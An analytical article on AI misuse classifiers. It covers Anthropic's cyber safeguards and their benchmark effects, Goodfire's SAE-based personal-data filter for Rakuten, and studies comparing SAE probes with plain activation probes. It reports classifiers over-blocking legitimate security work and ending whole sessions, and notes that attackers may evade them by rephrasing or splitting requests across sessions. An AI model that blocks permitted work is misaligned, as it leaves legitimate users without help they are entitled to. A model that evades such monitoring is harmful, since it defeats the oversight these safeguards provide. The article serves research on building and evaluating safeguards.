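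In June, Anthropic released one model in two configurations. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, while Claude Fable 5 was for general use and blocked high-risk work in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic used the same arrangement for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. The table shows how the company treated different kinds of security work on three of these models.

| Category | Example | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
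|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing computer worms | Monitor only | Block | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits | Monitor only | Block | Block |
| Other dual use | Finding common vulnerabilities | Monitor only | Allow by default | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding | Allow | Allow | Allow, with some false alarms |

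It is less clear what kind of classifier makes these decisions. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic refers to "probe classifiers" similar to those in its work on CBRN content. For Opus 4.8, it writes that its cyber safeguards rely on "probe-based classifiers". Both system cards link to Anthropic's article on the CBRN system, where a probe sends suspicious exchanges to a text classifier before the system blocks anything. "Probe-based" could therefore mean such a cascade, or a probe that blocks on its own. This matters to users because the text classifier in a cascade can correct some of the probe's false alarms.

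In its description of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic calls them "safety classifiers" and does not specify whether they take activations or text as input.

### Benchmarks with the safeguards on

The most informative figures come from the system card for Opus 4.8. Anthropic ran several hacking benchmarks twice, once without safeguards and once with the default ones:

| Benchmark | Result counted as a success | Opus 4.8 without safeguards | Opus 4.8 with safeguards |
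|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproducing a known vulnerability on the first attempt | 78.8% | 1.0% |
| Firefox 147 | Gaining at least partial control of the browser's JavaScript engine | 68.8% | 0% |
| Firefox 147 | Writing a full working exploit | 8.8% | 0% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Finding a flaw without hints and using it to write outside the permitted memory | 18.1% | 4.9% |

On CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks, the safeguards reduced successes from about 1,190 to about 15. They were less effective on Opus 4.7, where the success rate fell from 73.1% to 7.1%, leaving about 107 successes. Anthropic does not explain the difference. It may have improved the safeguards in the meantime, or the probes may differ in quality because each model needs a probe trained on its own activations.

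The safeguards were least effective on OSS-Fuzz, where the success rate fell by only about three quarters. This benchmark may also be the closest to what a skilled attacker does, because the model has to find the flaw itself. Much of that work is searching for vulnerabilities, which Anthropic does not block by default on Opus 4.8, so the safeguards may have let the model continue until it was close to an exploit.

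These results show that the default safeguards stop most undisguised exploit work, but they do not give the classifier's recall for a single exchange, because an agent takes many steps to finish such a task and one block can end the attempt. ExploitBench, another of the benchmarks, allowed 300 steps. If steps were independent, a classifier that caught only 2% of harmful steps would interrupt 99.8% of attempts of that length. A harmless session of 300 steps would have a 14% chance of at least one block at a false positive rate of 0.05% per step, which is about as low as the flag rate of Anthropic's CBRN system. Real steps are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

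The benchmark tasks were also undisguised, whereas an attacker would probably rephrase requests or split them across several sessions. The near-total block on CyberGym may also stop some legitimate work. Reproducing a known vulnerability is a step towards an exploit, but company security teams also do this to check whether a flaw affects their own software.

The system card gives no false positive rate for the cyber safeguards. It reports that Opus 4.8 refused 0.36% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects when developers accessed it directly. However, Anthropic measured this before adding the safeguards used in deployment, so the figure excludes requests blocked by probes.

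Google DeepMind's disclosure is much more useful for judging probes as a method. Kramár and colleagues published their designs, test results and baselines, so readers can see where each probe fails. Anthropic has published neither the design and test data for its cyber probes nor a comparison with a text classifier or plain baseline. Its benchmark results show that the safeguards as a whole have a large effect, which Google has not shown for its live system. But they cannot show how much of that effect comes from the probes, or whether a text classifier would have done as well. Anthropic's detailed results on CBRN content can't replace this missing evidence, because harmful and legitimate requests are harder to tell apart in cybersecurity.

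### A wider safety margin for Fable 5

Anthropic set the boundary for Fable 5 more cautiously than for earlier models, in effect lowering the threshold for blocking. With this "safety margin", as Anthropic calls it, the classifiers also block requests that are probably acceptable but not clearly so. Anthropic acknowledges that it still blocks "a large fraction" of low-risk dual-use requests, but does not say what percentage of these or of benign requests it blocks.

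Under Fable 5's rules, Anthropic also wants to allow searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can find, and to block searches for those that only Fable 5 or a top expert could find. This is difficult to judge because the request may be the same in both cases, for example to check a program for security problems. A classifier that runs during the answer has more information, but it still has to estimate how hard the vulnerability would be for other models to find.

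The right answer also changes over time. In a draft severity scale, Anthropic rates a jailbreak partly by what it adds to an attacker's existing tools. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been severe if no other tool could find it. Today the same jailbreak would have a severity of zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. Training labels based on this rule would go out of date as other models improve, and engineers would have to relabel the examples and retrain the classifier.

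Anthropic invites outside researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through a public programme. The draft scale could make those reports easier to compare, but it does not measure how often the classifiers fail.

### Who can get an exemption

The Cyber Verification Program began with a single level of access. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, it could lift blocks on high-risk dual-use work such as exploiting vulnerabilities, but not on prohibited activities such as writing ransomware. In October 2026, Anthropic replaced it with three levels, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

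| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration tests, exploit development | Organizations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, after a review with the US government | 25 |

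The new programme covers recent Opus, Sonnet and Mythos models, so a researcher who finds Fable too restrictive can apply to use Mythos. In the spring, only vetted partners could use Mythos Preview. An individual with a paid plan can now get access after an identity check, though some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, remain forbidden at every level.

In another version of the help page, Anthropic writes that members get "reduced blocking classifiers" and that the programme requires human review of automated flags by default. Members are therefore blocked less but monitored more closely. Most must also let Anthropic retain their data, although some organizations are exempt.

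No classifier can tell a penetration tester from a criminal who sends the same request, so Anthropic needs this outside evidence of who is asking. But verification excludes some legitimate researchers. Anthropic says it may turn down organizations whose identity it cannot confirm and is more cautious with those that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. In the older help page, Anthropic said it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake.

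### Complaints from security researchers

Some users complained that a block affected the rest of the session. PiunikaWeb reported that once the system had flagged something in a conversation as a violation, it could reject even a simple follow-up message, and researchers had to start again. Either a probe or a text classifier could cause this, since activations carry traces of earlier text and a text classifier may receive the whole conversation.

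Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* reproduces the error message from Claude Code. The message advised users to edit their last message, start a new session or, after repeated refusals, switch to Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. The advice to switch suggests that the older model had weaker cyber safeguards or none. Anthropic approved Helton's application for dual-use work after a few days.

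People who needed an exemption could not always get one. In *Cyber blocks*, a discussion on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user described being sent back and forth between Anthropic and Cursor. Anthropic's form referred the user to Cursor, which had no application process and planned to offer one to enterprise customers first. The October programme accepts applications through third-party platforms, but only those that support it.

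In April 2026, users made more than 30 complaints that Claude Code had blocked apparently harmless content, according to SC Media's summary of an article in The Register. Some complaints concerned cybersecurity teaching material, and others concerned approved exemptions that the system did not recognise. The article attributed the problem to the classifier for Anthropic's general usage policy, which also blocked work in biology and ordinary programming, so the complaints do not measure the cyber probes' errors. They also cannot be used to calculate a false positive rate, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how many harmless sessions were not blocked or how many blocked users did not complain.

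Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now states that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers interrupt ordinary defensive work. It had listed reverse-engineering malware among the benign uses that Fable 5's classifiers should allow, but in October it warned that its safety classifiers might interrupt malware analysis and advised affected professionals to apply for the programme. Anthropic says that even approved members may be blocked from work that their access level permits.

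## Rakuten's personal-data filter built with Goodfire

Rakuten runs one of Japan's largest online marketplaces and offers AI agents to its customers, who may include their names or addresses in messages. Rakuten uses a classifier developed with Goodfire to remove such details before the messages go any further. The classifier takes SAE features as input, whereas Anthropic's CBRN probe and the probes that Google DeepMind has described take raw activations.

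### What the filter has to find

The filter looks for names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses. According to Goodfire's customer story *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, it is meant to keep these details from the outside companies that provide Rakuten with language models. Customers rarely try to stop a filter from detecting their own details, so it doesn't face determined attackers like those who tested Anthropic's CBRN system.

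The task is also difficult because the filter has to classify every token. A misuse classifier can give one verdict for a whole exchange, but Rakuten wants to remove the personal data and pass on the rest. For example, the filter should remove only the name from "Send the blue one to Yuki Tanaka". Goodfire considered missed personal data the worst error, so it focused on recall. False alarms also matter, because an agent can't recommend a hotel near Tokyo Station if the filter has wrongly removed the station's name as part of a customer's address.

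To protect customers' privacy, Goodfire trained the classifier only on synthetic messages written by a language model. Goodfire had no access to Rakuten's production data and could not predict how real messages would differ from the synthetic ones. Goodfire's Mark Bissell said in *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a February 2026 episode of the Latent Space podcast, that the team could evaluate the filter on real data but not train on it.

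The filter also has to work in English and Japanese. Bissell recalled that the way the model splits Japanese into tokens had caused many bugs. Llama's tokenizer works on bytes, and most Japanese characters take up three bytes, so it can split a rare character into several tokens. The labels in the training data then have to line up with fragments of characters. This is a likely source of the bugs, though Bissell did not describe them.

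### From a message to a list of features

Goodfire used Llama 3.1 8B as a sidecar. Rakuten would need a separate model even if it could read the main model's activations, because the provider would already have any personal data in the message by the time its model computed those activations. To keep that data from the provider, the filter has to finish before Rakuten sends the message on, so it can't run in parallel with the main model. This adds a delay, though probably a short one.

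The filter uses the activations at the end of layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. The later layers do not affect the probe, so engineers could stop the sidecar after layer 12. That would reduce its computation by about two thirds, to between 5 and 6 billion operations per token. Goodfire does not report whether Rakuten does this.

In the tests, Goodfire split messages into chunks of up to 128 tokens, each overlapping the next by 32. A message of 300 tokens becomes three chunks, covering tokens 1–128, 97–224 and 193–300. Because of the overlap, any address of up to 32 tokens fits entirely within at least one chunk. Goodfire used chunks because activations tend to get larger as the context gets longer, which can cause errors in a probe trained on shorter texts. For long messages, the overlap makes the sidecar process about a third more tokens.

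The SAE turns each activation into 32,768 features. Goodfire trained it on unlabelled English and Japanese web text and left it unchanged while training the probe. The filter uses only the encoder:

z = BatchTopK(W_enc h)

BatchTopK is a rule for deciding which features stay active. The older TopK rule keeps the k highest feature values on every token and sets the others to zero, so a word like "the" gets as many active features as a surname. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed choosing across a whole batch instead. For n tokens, the rule keeps the n × k highest values, however they are distributed among the tokens. An invented example with three tokens and k = 2 shows the difference:

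| Token | Feature values | Kept by TopK | Kept by BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Tanaka | 6, 5, 4 | 6, 5 | 6, 5, 4 |
| lives | 3, 1, 0.5 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |

Both rules keep six values, but BatchTopK keeps more of them for the surname. In one of the SAEs that Bussmann and colleagues trained, some tokens had a single active feature and others had more than 80. With an average of 32 active features per token, BatchTopK rebuilt activations more accurately than TopK on both models they tested, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They did not test whether the features make better inputs for a classifier.

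During training, whether a feature stays active depends on the other tokens in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues remove this dependence once training is over by using a fixed threshold:

θ = average over many batches of the lowest value that BatchTopK kept

With a threshold of 0.9, the lowest value kept in the example, the SAE would set every lower value to zero, whatever the neighbouring tokens are. Goodfire instead selects which values to keep across each sequence of tokens. The SAE might therefore set a weak feature on a customer's name to zero if a later sentence in the same chunk activates many features strongly. Goodfire does not explain why it selects by sequence or give its value of k.

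A random forest then classifies each token as a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. A random forest is a set of decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data, that vote on the label, and the label with the most votes is chosen. Goodfire also tried logistic regression and XGBoost, which builds trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. The random forest worked best on SAE features, and XGBoost on raw activations.

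### Exact and partial matches

Goodfire measured how many complete items of personal data, such as full addresses, each method found. A match is exact if the classifier marks all of the item's tokens and no others, and partial if it marks at least half of the item's tokens, even as the wrong kind of personal data.

Suppose a customer writes "Please deliver to 22 Elm Road, Leeds", and the address consists of five tokens: "22", "Elm", "Road", the comma and "Leeds".

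| Tokens marked | Share of address marked | Exact match | Partial match | Personal data left in the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 Elm Road, Leeds | 5 of 5 | Yes | Yes | None |
| to 22 Elm Road, Leeds | 5 of 5 | No | Yes | None |
| Elm Road, | 3 of 5 | No | Yes | House number and city |
| Road, | 2 of 5 | No | No | House number, street name and city |

Exact matching is stricter than privacy requires, because it counts removing the extra word "to" as a failure even though no personal data gets through. Partial matching is too lenient, because it counts the third case as a success even though the provider would receive the house number and the city. It also ignores harmless words marked by mistake, so a classifier that marked every token would have 100% partial-match recall. Rakuten would probably learn more from the share of personal tokens that get through, but Goodfire did not use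 that measure.

### From synthetic to real messages

Goodfire compared the methods on three test sets, all in English and Japanese. The first contained synthetic messages like those used in training. The second, a mixed set, added synthetic messages that were closer to production data in format and in how often each kind of personal data appeared. The third contained real messages to Rakuten, and these messages varied more in format and length.

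Goodfire plots the recall and F1 scores for this comparison but gives only the ranking in its text. The SAE probe outperformed the probes on raw activations and was considerably more robust when moved from synthetic to real messages. Its advantage in robustness was largest over the plain probes, which classify each token from its own activation. Attention probes came closer but still did worse than the SAE probe on real messages, although Goodfire tried many settings and several designs.

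The attention probes also had an advantage in training, because Goodfire weighted each class by 1/√s, where s is the class's share of the tokens. A class with 1% of the tokens would get a weight of 10, and one with 95% would get about 1.03. Such weights usually raise recall on rare classes, here the personal data, but the SAE probe did better without them.

The choice of classifier also mattered. One of the attention probes took SAE features as input, and it too did worse than the random forest on features. The plain probes on raw activations may have used the wrong kind of classifier. Both XGBoost and the random forest consist of decision trees, which use one entry of their input at a time. In Bricken and colleagues' bioweapons study, decision trees also did worse on raw activations than on features.

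Logistic regression avoids this problem because it can combine all the entries of an activation at once. Goodfire found that logistic regression did worse than XGBoost on raw activations, but does not say which test data it used for the comparison. A simple classifier can do slightly worse on synthetic messages but lose less performance when moved to real ones, so it would have been useful to publish how logistic regression did on the real messages.

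The mixed test set contains examples that imitate the format of real messages without using customers' data. Adding similar examples to the training data might have helped all the methods and narrowed the gap between them, but Goodfire does not report trying this.

Most earlier studies found no advantage for SAE features, and Goodfire suggests that the size of the shift from synthetic to real data may be one reason its results differed.

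### A smaller text classifier did at least as well

Goodfire also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a text model developed at Microsoft, on the task. DeBERTa did not use another model's activations, but its recall equalled the SAE probe's on exact matches and was higher on partial matches. According to Goodfire, it was also considerably smaller than the sidecar.

Goodfire does not give DeBERTa's size, but the larger versions have roughly 400 million parameters. A model of that size needs about 0.8 billion operations per token, a twentieth of what a full pass through Llama 3.1 8B needs. Even if the sidecar stopped after layer 12, DeBERTa would need about a seventh as many operations as the sidecar.

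DeBERTa may have an advantage because it can use the text on both sides of a word, while Llama can use only what comes before. In Japanese, the honorific "san" follows a person's name, so Llama's activation for "Tanaka" can't reflect the "san" that would confirm this is a person. Goodfire did not test whether this affected the results.

Goodfire says that developers shouldn't choose a probe over a fine-tuned model in some contexts. But it argues that probes are easier to extend, since each new one adds almost no computation and leaves the existing ones unchanged. To extend a fine-tuned classifier, developers have to retrain the model and make sure it still performs well on its old tasks, or run a second model beside it.

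How much this matters depends on how many kinds of content a company wants to detect. With the figures above, a full sidecar would need less computation than separate DeBERTa models only if it replaced more than about 20 of them, or more than about seven if it stopped after layer 12. Rakuten appears to need far fewer. Saito and Hirate's (2025) presentation on the company's AI safety measures, *楽天グループにおけるAI Safety対策について*, lists three kinds of content that Rakuten's guardrails detect: private information, attempts to manipulate the model through prompts, and toxic or malicious content. A company might still prefer a sidecar that needs more computation, because it makes each new category quicker to add.

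A plain probe on the same sidecar would be just as easy to extend. The added benefit of SAE features is that people can read them. Goodfire writes that the features its probe uses are very interpretable, but it does not report those results. A random forest is also harder to follow than the short decision trees that Bricken and colleagues built, because it combines the votes of many trees.

### What the cost and F1 comparisons show

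Goodfire compared the SAE probe with larger language models prompted to find the personal data. The probe performed comparably, while GPT-5 Mini cost about 10 times as much and Claude Opus 4.1 about 500 times as much. In the customer story, Goodfire gives a range of 15 to 500 times, without explaining why the lower figure differs.

These savings are a good reason not to send every message to a large model. They are not evidence for SAEs, since Goodfire notes that a probe on raw activations would save as much. Most of the saving comes from using a small model and not having it write an answer, and DeBERTa would have both advantages too. The comparison dates from October 2025, so the ratios may differ for current models and prices.

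Goodfire's most striking result is a comparison between the SAE probe and the same small model used with a prompt. The probe had an F1 score of 96%, while Llama 3.1 8B had 51% when prompted to find the personal data. The F1 score combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. With perfect precision, an F1 of 96% would correspond to a recall of 92.3%, and any lower precision would require a higher recall. The probe therefore missed at most 7.7% of the personal data in this test. The prompted model's F1 was 51%, so its recall could have been anywhere from 34% to 100%.

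Goodfire concludes that activations can contain a lot of information that is hard to extract by prompting the model. This is plausible, but comparing the probe with a prompted model is weak evidence for interpretability as a method, because only the probe learned from labelled examples. The prompted model also had to write its answer as text, so it could recognise an address and still lose points for getting the boundaries wrong.

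Goodfire trained its main SAE on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had not trained to follow instructions, and writes that the prompted model was "the exact same model". If that means the base version, its low score is unsurprising, and the version trained to follow instructions would probably have done better.

Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning can also work, and its own DeBERTa results confirm this. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on the same synthetic messages and comparing it with the probe would better test what activations add. If the fine-tuned model also scored around 96%, the labelled examples would explain the gap, and the probe's advantages would be that it takes less compute to train and that further probes are easy to add.

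### English-only data and wrong labels

On synthetic data similar to the training data, the SAE probe did better than the raw-activation probe on Japanese messages and on Japanese and English messages combined, but not on English messages alone. The English result matters less to Rakuten, many of whose customers do not write in English, than to a company that wants to use the method for English-speaking customers.

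The language comparison does not isolate the effect of language, however, because Goodfire used different SAEs for each setting. For Japanese, it switched to the instruction-following version of Llama, a slightly different SAE design and 32 features per activation entry instead of eight (about 131,000 in total). The plots also cover only synthetic data. Goodfire does not report whether SAE features would still help with English messages in the move to real data, where their advantage was otherwise largest.

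Llama 3.1 does not officially support Japanese, so it may represent Japanese personal data less clearly. The SAE had also been trained on unlabelled Japanese web text, which gave it an advantage like the one Bricken and colleagues' SAEs got from biology text. This extra training is a legitimate benefit of SAEs, because unlabelled text is easy to obtain, but the features' advantage may come partly from the additional data.

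Goodfire also tested how errors in the training labels affect the probes. It mislabelled between 1% and 50% of the training data by assigning random personal-data tokens to the wrong category, such as labelling part of an address as a phone number. In Goodfire's plots, the SAE probes generally did better than the raw-activation probes, even on English-only data.

This test covers only mistakes that confuse one kind of personal data with another. Labeling a customer's address as harmless would be more dangerous, because the classifier might then learn to let addresses through. Confusing an address with a phone number would not count as an error under partial matching, which accepts any category of personal data. Nearly all the probes in this test were random forests, which probably work better on SAE features than on raw activations. That may be why the SAE probes did better on English here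 but not in the language comparison.

On the podcast, Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, attributed the SAE probe's success at Rakuten largely to noisy data. She said that with good datasets, SAE probes had not had this advantage, and raw-activation probes had done better in many of Goodfire's attempts to detect hallucinations, harmful intent or personal data. Her statement is more credible because Goodfire sells interpretability tools and has little reason to play down SAEs. A company with reliable labels may therefore not get the same result as Rakuten.

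### Evidence that Rakuten uses the filter

In a research post published on October 28, 2025, with co-authors from Rakuten, Goodfire says that Rakuten deployed the SAE probes and calls this "the first known enterprise application of SAEs for language model guardrails". At the top of the post, Goodfire more cautiously calls it "one of the first uses" of SAEs with a production model. The known details of Anthropic's and Google's classifiers contradict neither claim. But companies rarely publish how their guardrails work, and Anthropic has not disclosed what its cyber probes take as input, so outsiders cannot confirm that Rakuten was first.

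There is fairly good evidence that Rakuten deployed the filter. In December 2024, Goodfire named Rakuten as an early user of Ember, its platform for working with SAE features, and listed research on personal data among its partners' projects. In February 2026, Deng told Latent Space that the filter had been in use for a few months and processed all of Rakuten's user queries every day. Rakuten co-authored the research post, so Goodfire is unlikely to have misrepresented the basic facts.

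There is much less evidence of how well the filter works in live use. In the customer story, Goodfire credits it with "best-in-class recall" and strong robustness in production, but gives no error rates from after the launch. The 44 million people in the story's title are Rakuten's monthly active users in Japan, and Goodfire does not say how many of them write to the AI agents. The test on real messages is better evidence of recall than the misuse studies had, because people can label an address in an ordinary message much more easily than they can find a rare attack. But customers' messages change over time, so a score from before the launch does not show how well the filter works a year later.

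Rakuten's own publications describe filters for personal data without mentioning Goodfire or SAEs. Rakuten states in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (April 2025) that it develops and applies guardrails to remove personal data from the inputs and outputs of generative models. It answered "N/A" when asked how it advances research in several areas, including interpretability, although it was already working with Goodfire. This probably means little, because Rakuten gave the same answer to many other questions.

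Saito and Hirate, both managers at Rakuten, presented to a Japanese government panel on AI security eleven days before Goodfire published its post. They demonstrated a guardrail that protects personal data and showed how a monitoring platform records its decisions. They also described a customer service assistant at Rakuten Mobile, the group's phone company, that masks and filters personal data. They cited a Rakuten patent for the masking, with a 2023 application number that predates the partnership with Goodfire. Rakuten therefore seems to have had at least one other method, and it is unclear from the presentation which one the guardrail used.

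It is also unclear whether the filter is still running. The February podcast appears to be the latest public statement that it is. That month, Goodfire added a note to its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* saying it had deprecated its SAE demo and API. The deprecation does not necessarily affect Rakuten, which had a custom system, and Deng said at the time that the two companies were exploring further work together.

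Goodfire has since moved on to other products and methods. *Thinking in Silico*, an August 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, covers the company's new research platform. In it, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, criticises the simple picture behind ordinary SAEs, in which a model is a collection of separate concepts, each with its own direction. The episode's notes list the Rakuten project only as background and include no news of the filter.

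## Whether sparse features do better than plain probes

Most published comparisons favour plain probes, which Anthropic and Google DeepMind use, over SAE probes, which Rakuten uses. Goodfire's result at Rakuten is the most prominent exception. Plain probes are also the older method. Alain used them in 2016 to study the intermediate layers of neural networks, and most work on SAEs for language models followed two papers from 2023, according to Kantamneni and colleagues.

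### What features could add

A probe on features resembles a linear probe more than it may seem to. If a logistic regression gives feature i the weight v_i, its value before the sigmoid is

z = Σ_i v_i ReLU(W_i · h + b_i) + c

Inactive features contribute nothing to this sum. If A is the set of features active on a token, then

z = (Σ_(i in A) v_i W_i) · h + constant

A probe on 16 SAE features is a linear probe whose weights are a mixture of directions that the SAE found without labels. Unlike in a plain probe, the mixture can change from token to token as different features become active. But the probe can only combine those 16 directions, while a plain probe can use any direction. The restriction helps if one of the 16 closely matches the target, because the probe then needs few labelled examples and is less likely to learn accidental patterns. If none does, the probe can only approximate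 the target.

### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether this restriction helps. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a tweet expressed happiness. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the probes used only the activation at the last token. They used only logistic regression on sparse features, but tried five methods on raw activations, including logistic regression, XGBoost and small neural networks.

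The researchers then imagined an engineer who trains every available method, picks the one with the best AUROC on validation data, and measures it on separate test data. They compared the engineer's results with and without SAE probes among the options. This guards against the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting whichever does best on the test data. Suppose an SAE probe scores 0.92 on validation data and a plain probe scores 0.91, so the engineer picks the SAE probe. If their test scores are 0.88 and 0.90, including the SAE probe has lowered the engineer's result by 0.02.

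With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the engineer picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and got slightly worse results on average. This did not surprise the researchers, since features have little to add when good data is plentiful. They then made the tasks harder in four ways:

| Condition | What the researchers changed | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain from adding SAE probes |
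| Class imbalance | Between 5% and 95% of examples positive | No meaningful gain from adding SAE probes |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | SAE probe no better than logistic regression on raw activations |
| Distribution shift | Altered test examples for eight tasks | SAE probe worse than logistic regression on raw activations |

The researchers compared one SAE probe directly with one plain probe for label noise and distribution shift, because the validation data would have misled the engineer in those cases.

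The results under distribution shift are the most relevant to deployed classifiers, and one task shows how features can fail. The task was to detect whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". A single feature did this with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French. They then translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature was specific to the English phrase rather than the concept of a living room. It was most active on the English version and not active at all on the French one.

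The researchers also considered whether the SAE probes had picked up irrelevant features. They had OpenAI's o1 model rank eight features by relevance for each of three tasks, then dropped the least relevant. On two of the tasks this raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it. The relevant features also worked poorly on the new data.

These results seem to conflict with Bricken and colleagues, who saw a slight advantage for features on some of their bioweapons data. Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the baseline in that work was too weak, since it max-pooled the raw activations as well as the features, and max-pooling works poorly for raw activations. When Kantamneni and colleagues max-pooled the features, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they also allowed attention probes on raw activations, the share fell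 to 8.7%.

They report running the pooling test on 60 datasets, but the three percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. If the total was 46, the drop from 19.6% to 8.7% comes from only five datasets. The result still shows that much of an apparent advantage for features can disappear when researchers put equal effort into the alternative.

The researchers used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B for every task because plain probes did best there. A reader commenting on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a forum post about the study, argued that this was unfair to sparse probes, because a concept may correspond to a few features at one layer but not at another. A plain probe can work around this by combining many directions, which a probe on a few features cannot do. The objection is reasonable, though features are less convenient if an operator has to search for the right layer for each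 task.

Despite its size, the study also provides limited evidence about detecting misuse, because few of its tasks resemble detecting dangerous requests, nobody was trying to evade the probes, and even the rarest class made up 5% of the examples. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested a task much closer to live screening.

### Detecting harmful intent at Google DeepMind

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on probes for harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They had expected a probe on a few features to have less capacity to learn accidental patterns than a plain probe, and so to work better on unfamiliar prompts.

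The training data had 4,046 examples, drawn from harmful requests in HarmBench, a set of prompts for testing safeguards, and harmless ones in Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The researchers wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks and turned some into harmless tasks, for example by asking how many words the request contained. Alarming words could therefore appear in both classes, so a classifier had to recognise what the user wanted. The shifted test set had 3,850 examples, built from other collections of prompts, two jailbreaks absent from the training data, and new harmless tasks such as finding synonyms.

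The plain linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the original data and about 0.999 on the shifted data. Probes on a single feature did much worse and could not fit the training set. Probes on about 20 features were nearly perfect on data like that used in training, but clearly worse on the shifted data. The researchers had predicted the opposite.

The researchers wondered whether the SAE did worse because its training data had contained no real chat answers. Further training on chat data closed about half of the gap to the plain probe. There were no significant differences between several versions of this training, including one that used the probe's own prompts.

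The researchers also trained a linear probe on the activations that the SAE's decoder rebuilt from all the features. On ordinary test data, it scored only 0.0018 lower than a probe on the original activations, but on the shifted data it scored 0.048 lower. The SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts. Selecting too few features cannot explain the drop, because this probe could use all of them. The extra chat training reduced the drop on the shifted data only to 0.039.

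Smith and colleagues consider several other causes. The model may not represent "harmful intent" as a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not give a good sparse probe. The SAE may also have features for accidental patterns that are as clear as its features for danger, so training a sparse probe would not favor the features for danger. They suspect several of these causes contributed.

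The plain probe was so close to perfect that the test could hardly have shown an advantage for features, though it could have shown that they were worse. Even so, the test is stronger evidence about misuse classifiers than most of the 113 tasks, because it combined harmful requests with new jailbreaks. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, obtained a similar result at about the same time with probes for deceptive behaviour.

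The team therefore gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. The probing experiment alone would not have changed its course, but other groups had found SAEs disappointing for removing knowledge from models and for steering their behaviour. Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to remain helpful for exploring unexplained failures. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, described the team's broader move from trying to reverse-engineer models to working directly on safety problems and measuring its progress on them. The study of cyber misuse probes for Gemini followed a month later. Its first two authors, Kramár and Engels, had each worked on one of the comparisons that found plain probes better.

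### Goodfire's four explanations

Goodfire was surprised that sparse features did better than plain probes in its work for Rakuten. It suggests this may be because the shift between training and live data was larger than in earlier studies, its SAE was smaller, it classified single tokens instead of whole prompts, and much of the text was Japanese.

A larger shift in the data cannot fully explain why sparse features did better at Goodfire. The shift probably was larger there than at Google DeepMind, where the plain probe did almost as well on the new prompts. But Goodfire's features already did better on synthetic Japanese and mixed-language messages like those in training, where there was no shift. At Google DeepMind, features did worse relative to the plain probe once the data shifted. If the size of the shift were decisive, a larger shift would be expected to widen that gap rather than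 reverse it.

There is only weak evidence that an SAE's size affects how well its features work in probes. Goodfire's main SAE had eight features for each entry of an activation, and Goodfire says most earlier work used 32. It expects larger SAEs to split concepts into narrower features, which may work poorly on new data if the probe has few training examples. But size made little difference to the results of Kantamneni and colleagues, whose smallest SAE had fewer than five features per entry (about 16,000 features for the 3,584 entries of a Gemma 2 9B activation). Goodfire's own Japanese SAE had 32 features per entry, and its features still did better than raw activations.

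These comparisons do not cover distribution shift, where Goodfire expects SAE size to matter. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their shift tests with only one SAE, which had about 131,000 features, or 37 per entry. The feature for the English phrase "living room" could be one of the narrow features Goodfire has in mind. A direct test would be to train SAEs of several sizes and compare them on the same shifted data.

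Goodfire's study does differ from the other two in classifying single tokens, but Goodfire is only partly right that the others classified whole prompts from the maximum value of each feature. Kantamneni and colleagues mostly used the last token. The kind of thing being detected may matter more than whether the classifier labels tokens or whole prompts. As Smith and colleagues point out, features did better in the other study on simple tasks for which the SAE had one highly relevant feature. Concrete items such as surnames and phone numbers may well have their own features, while harmful intent depends on the request as a whole. But this cannot explain why features did no better than raw activations on Goodfire's English messages, which also contain names and numbers.

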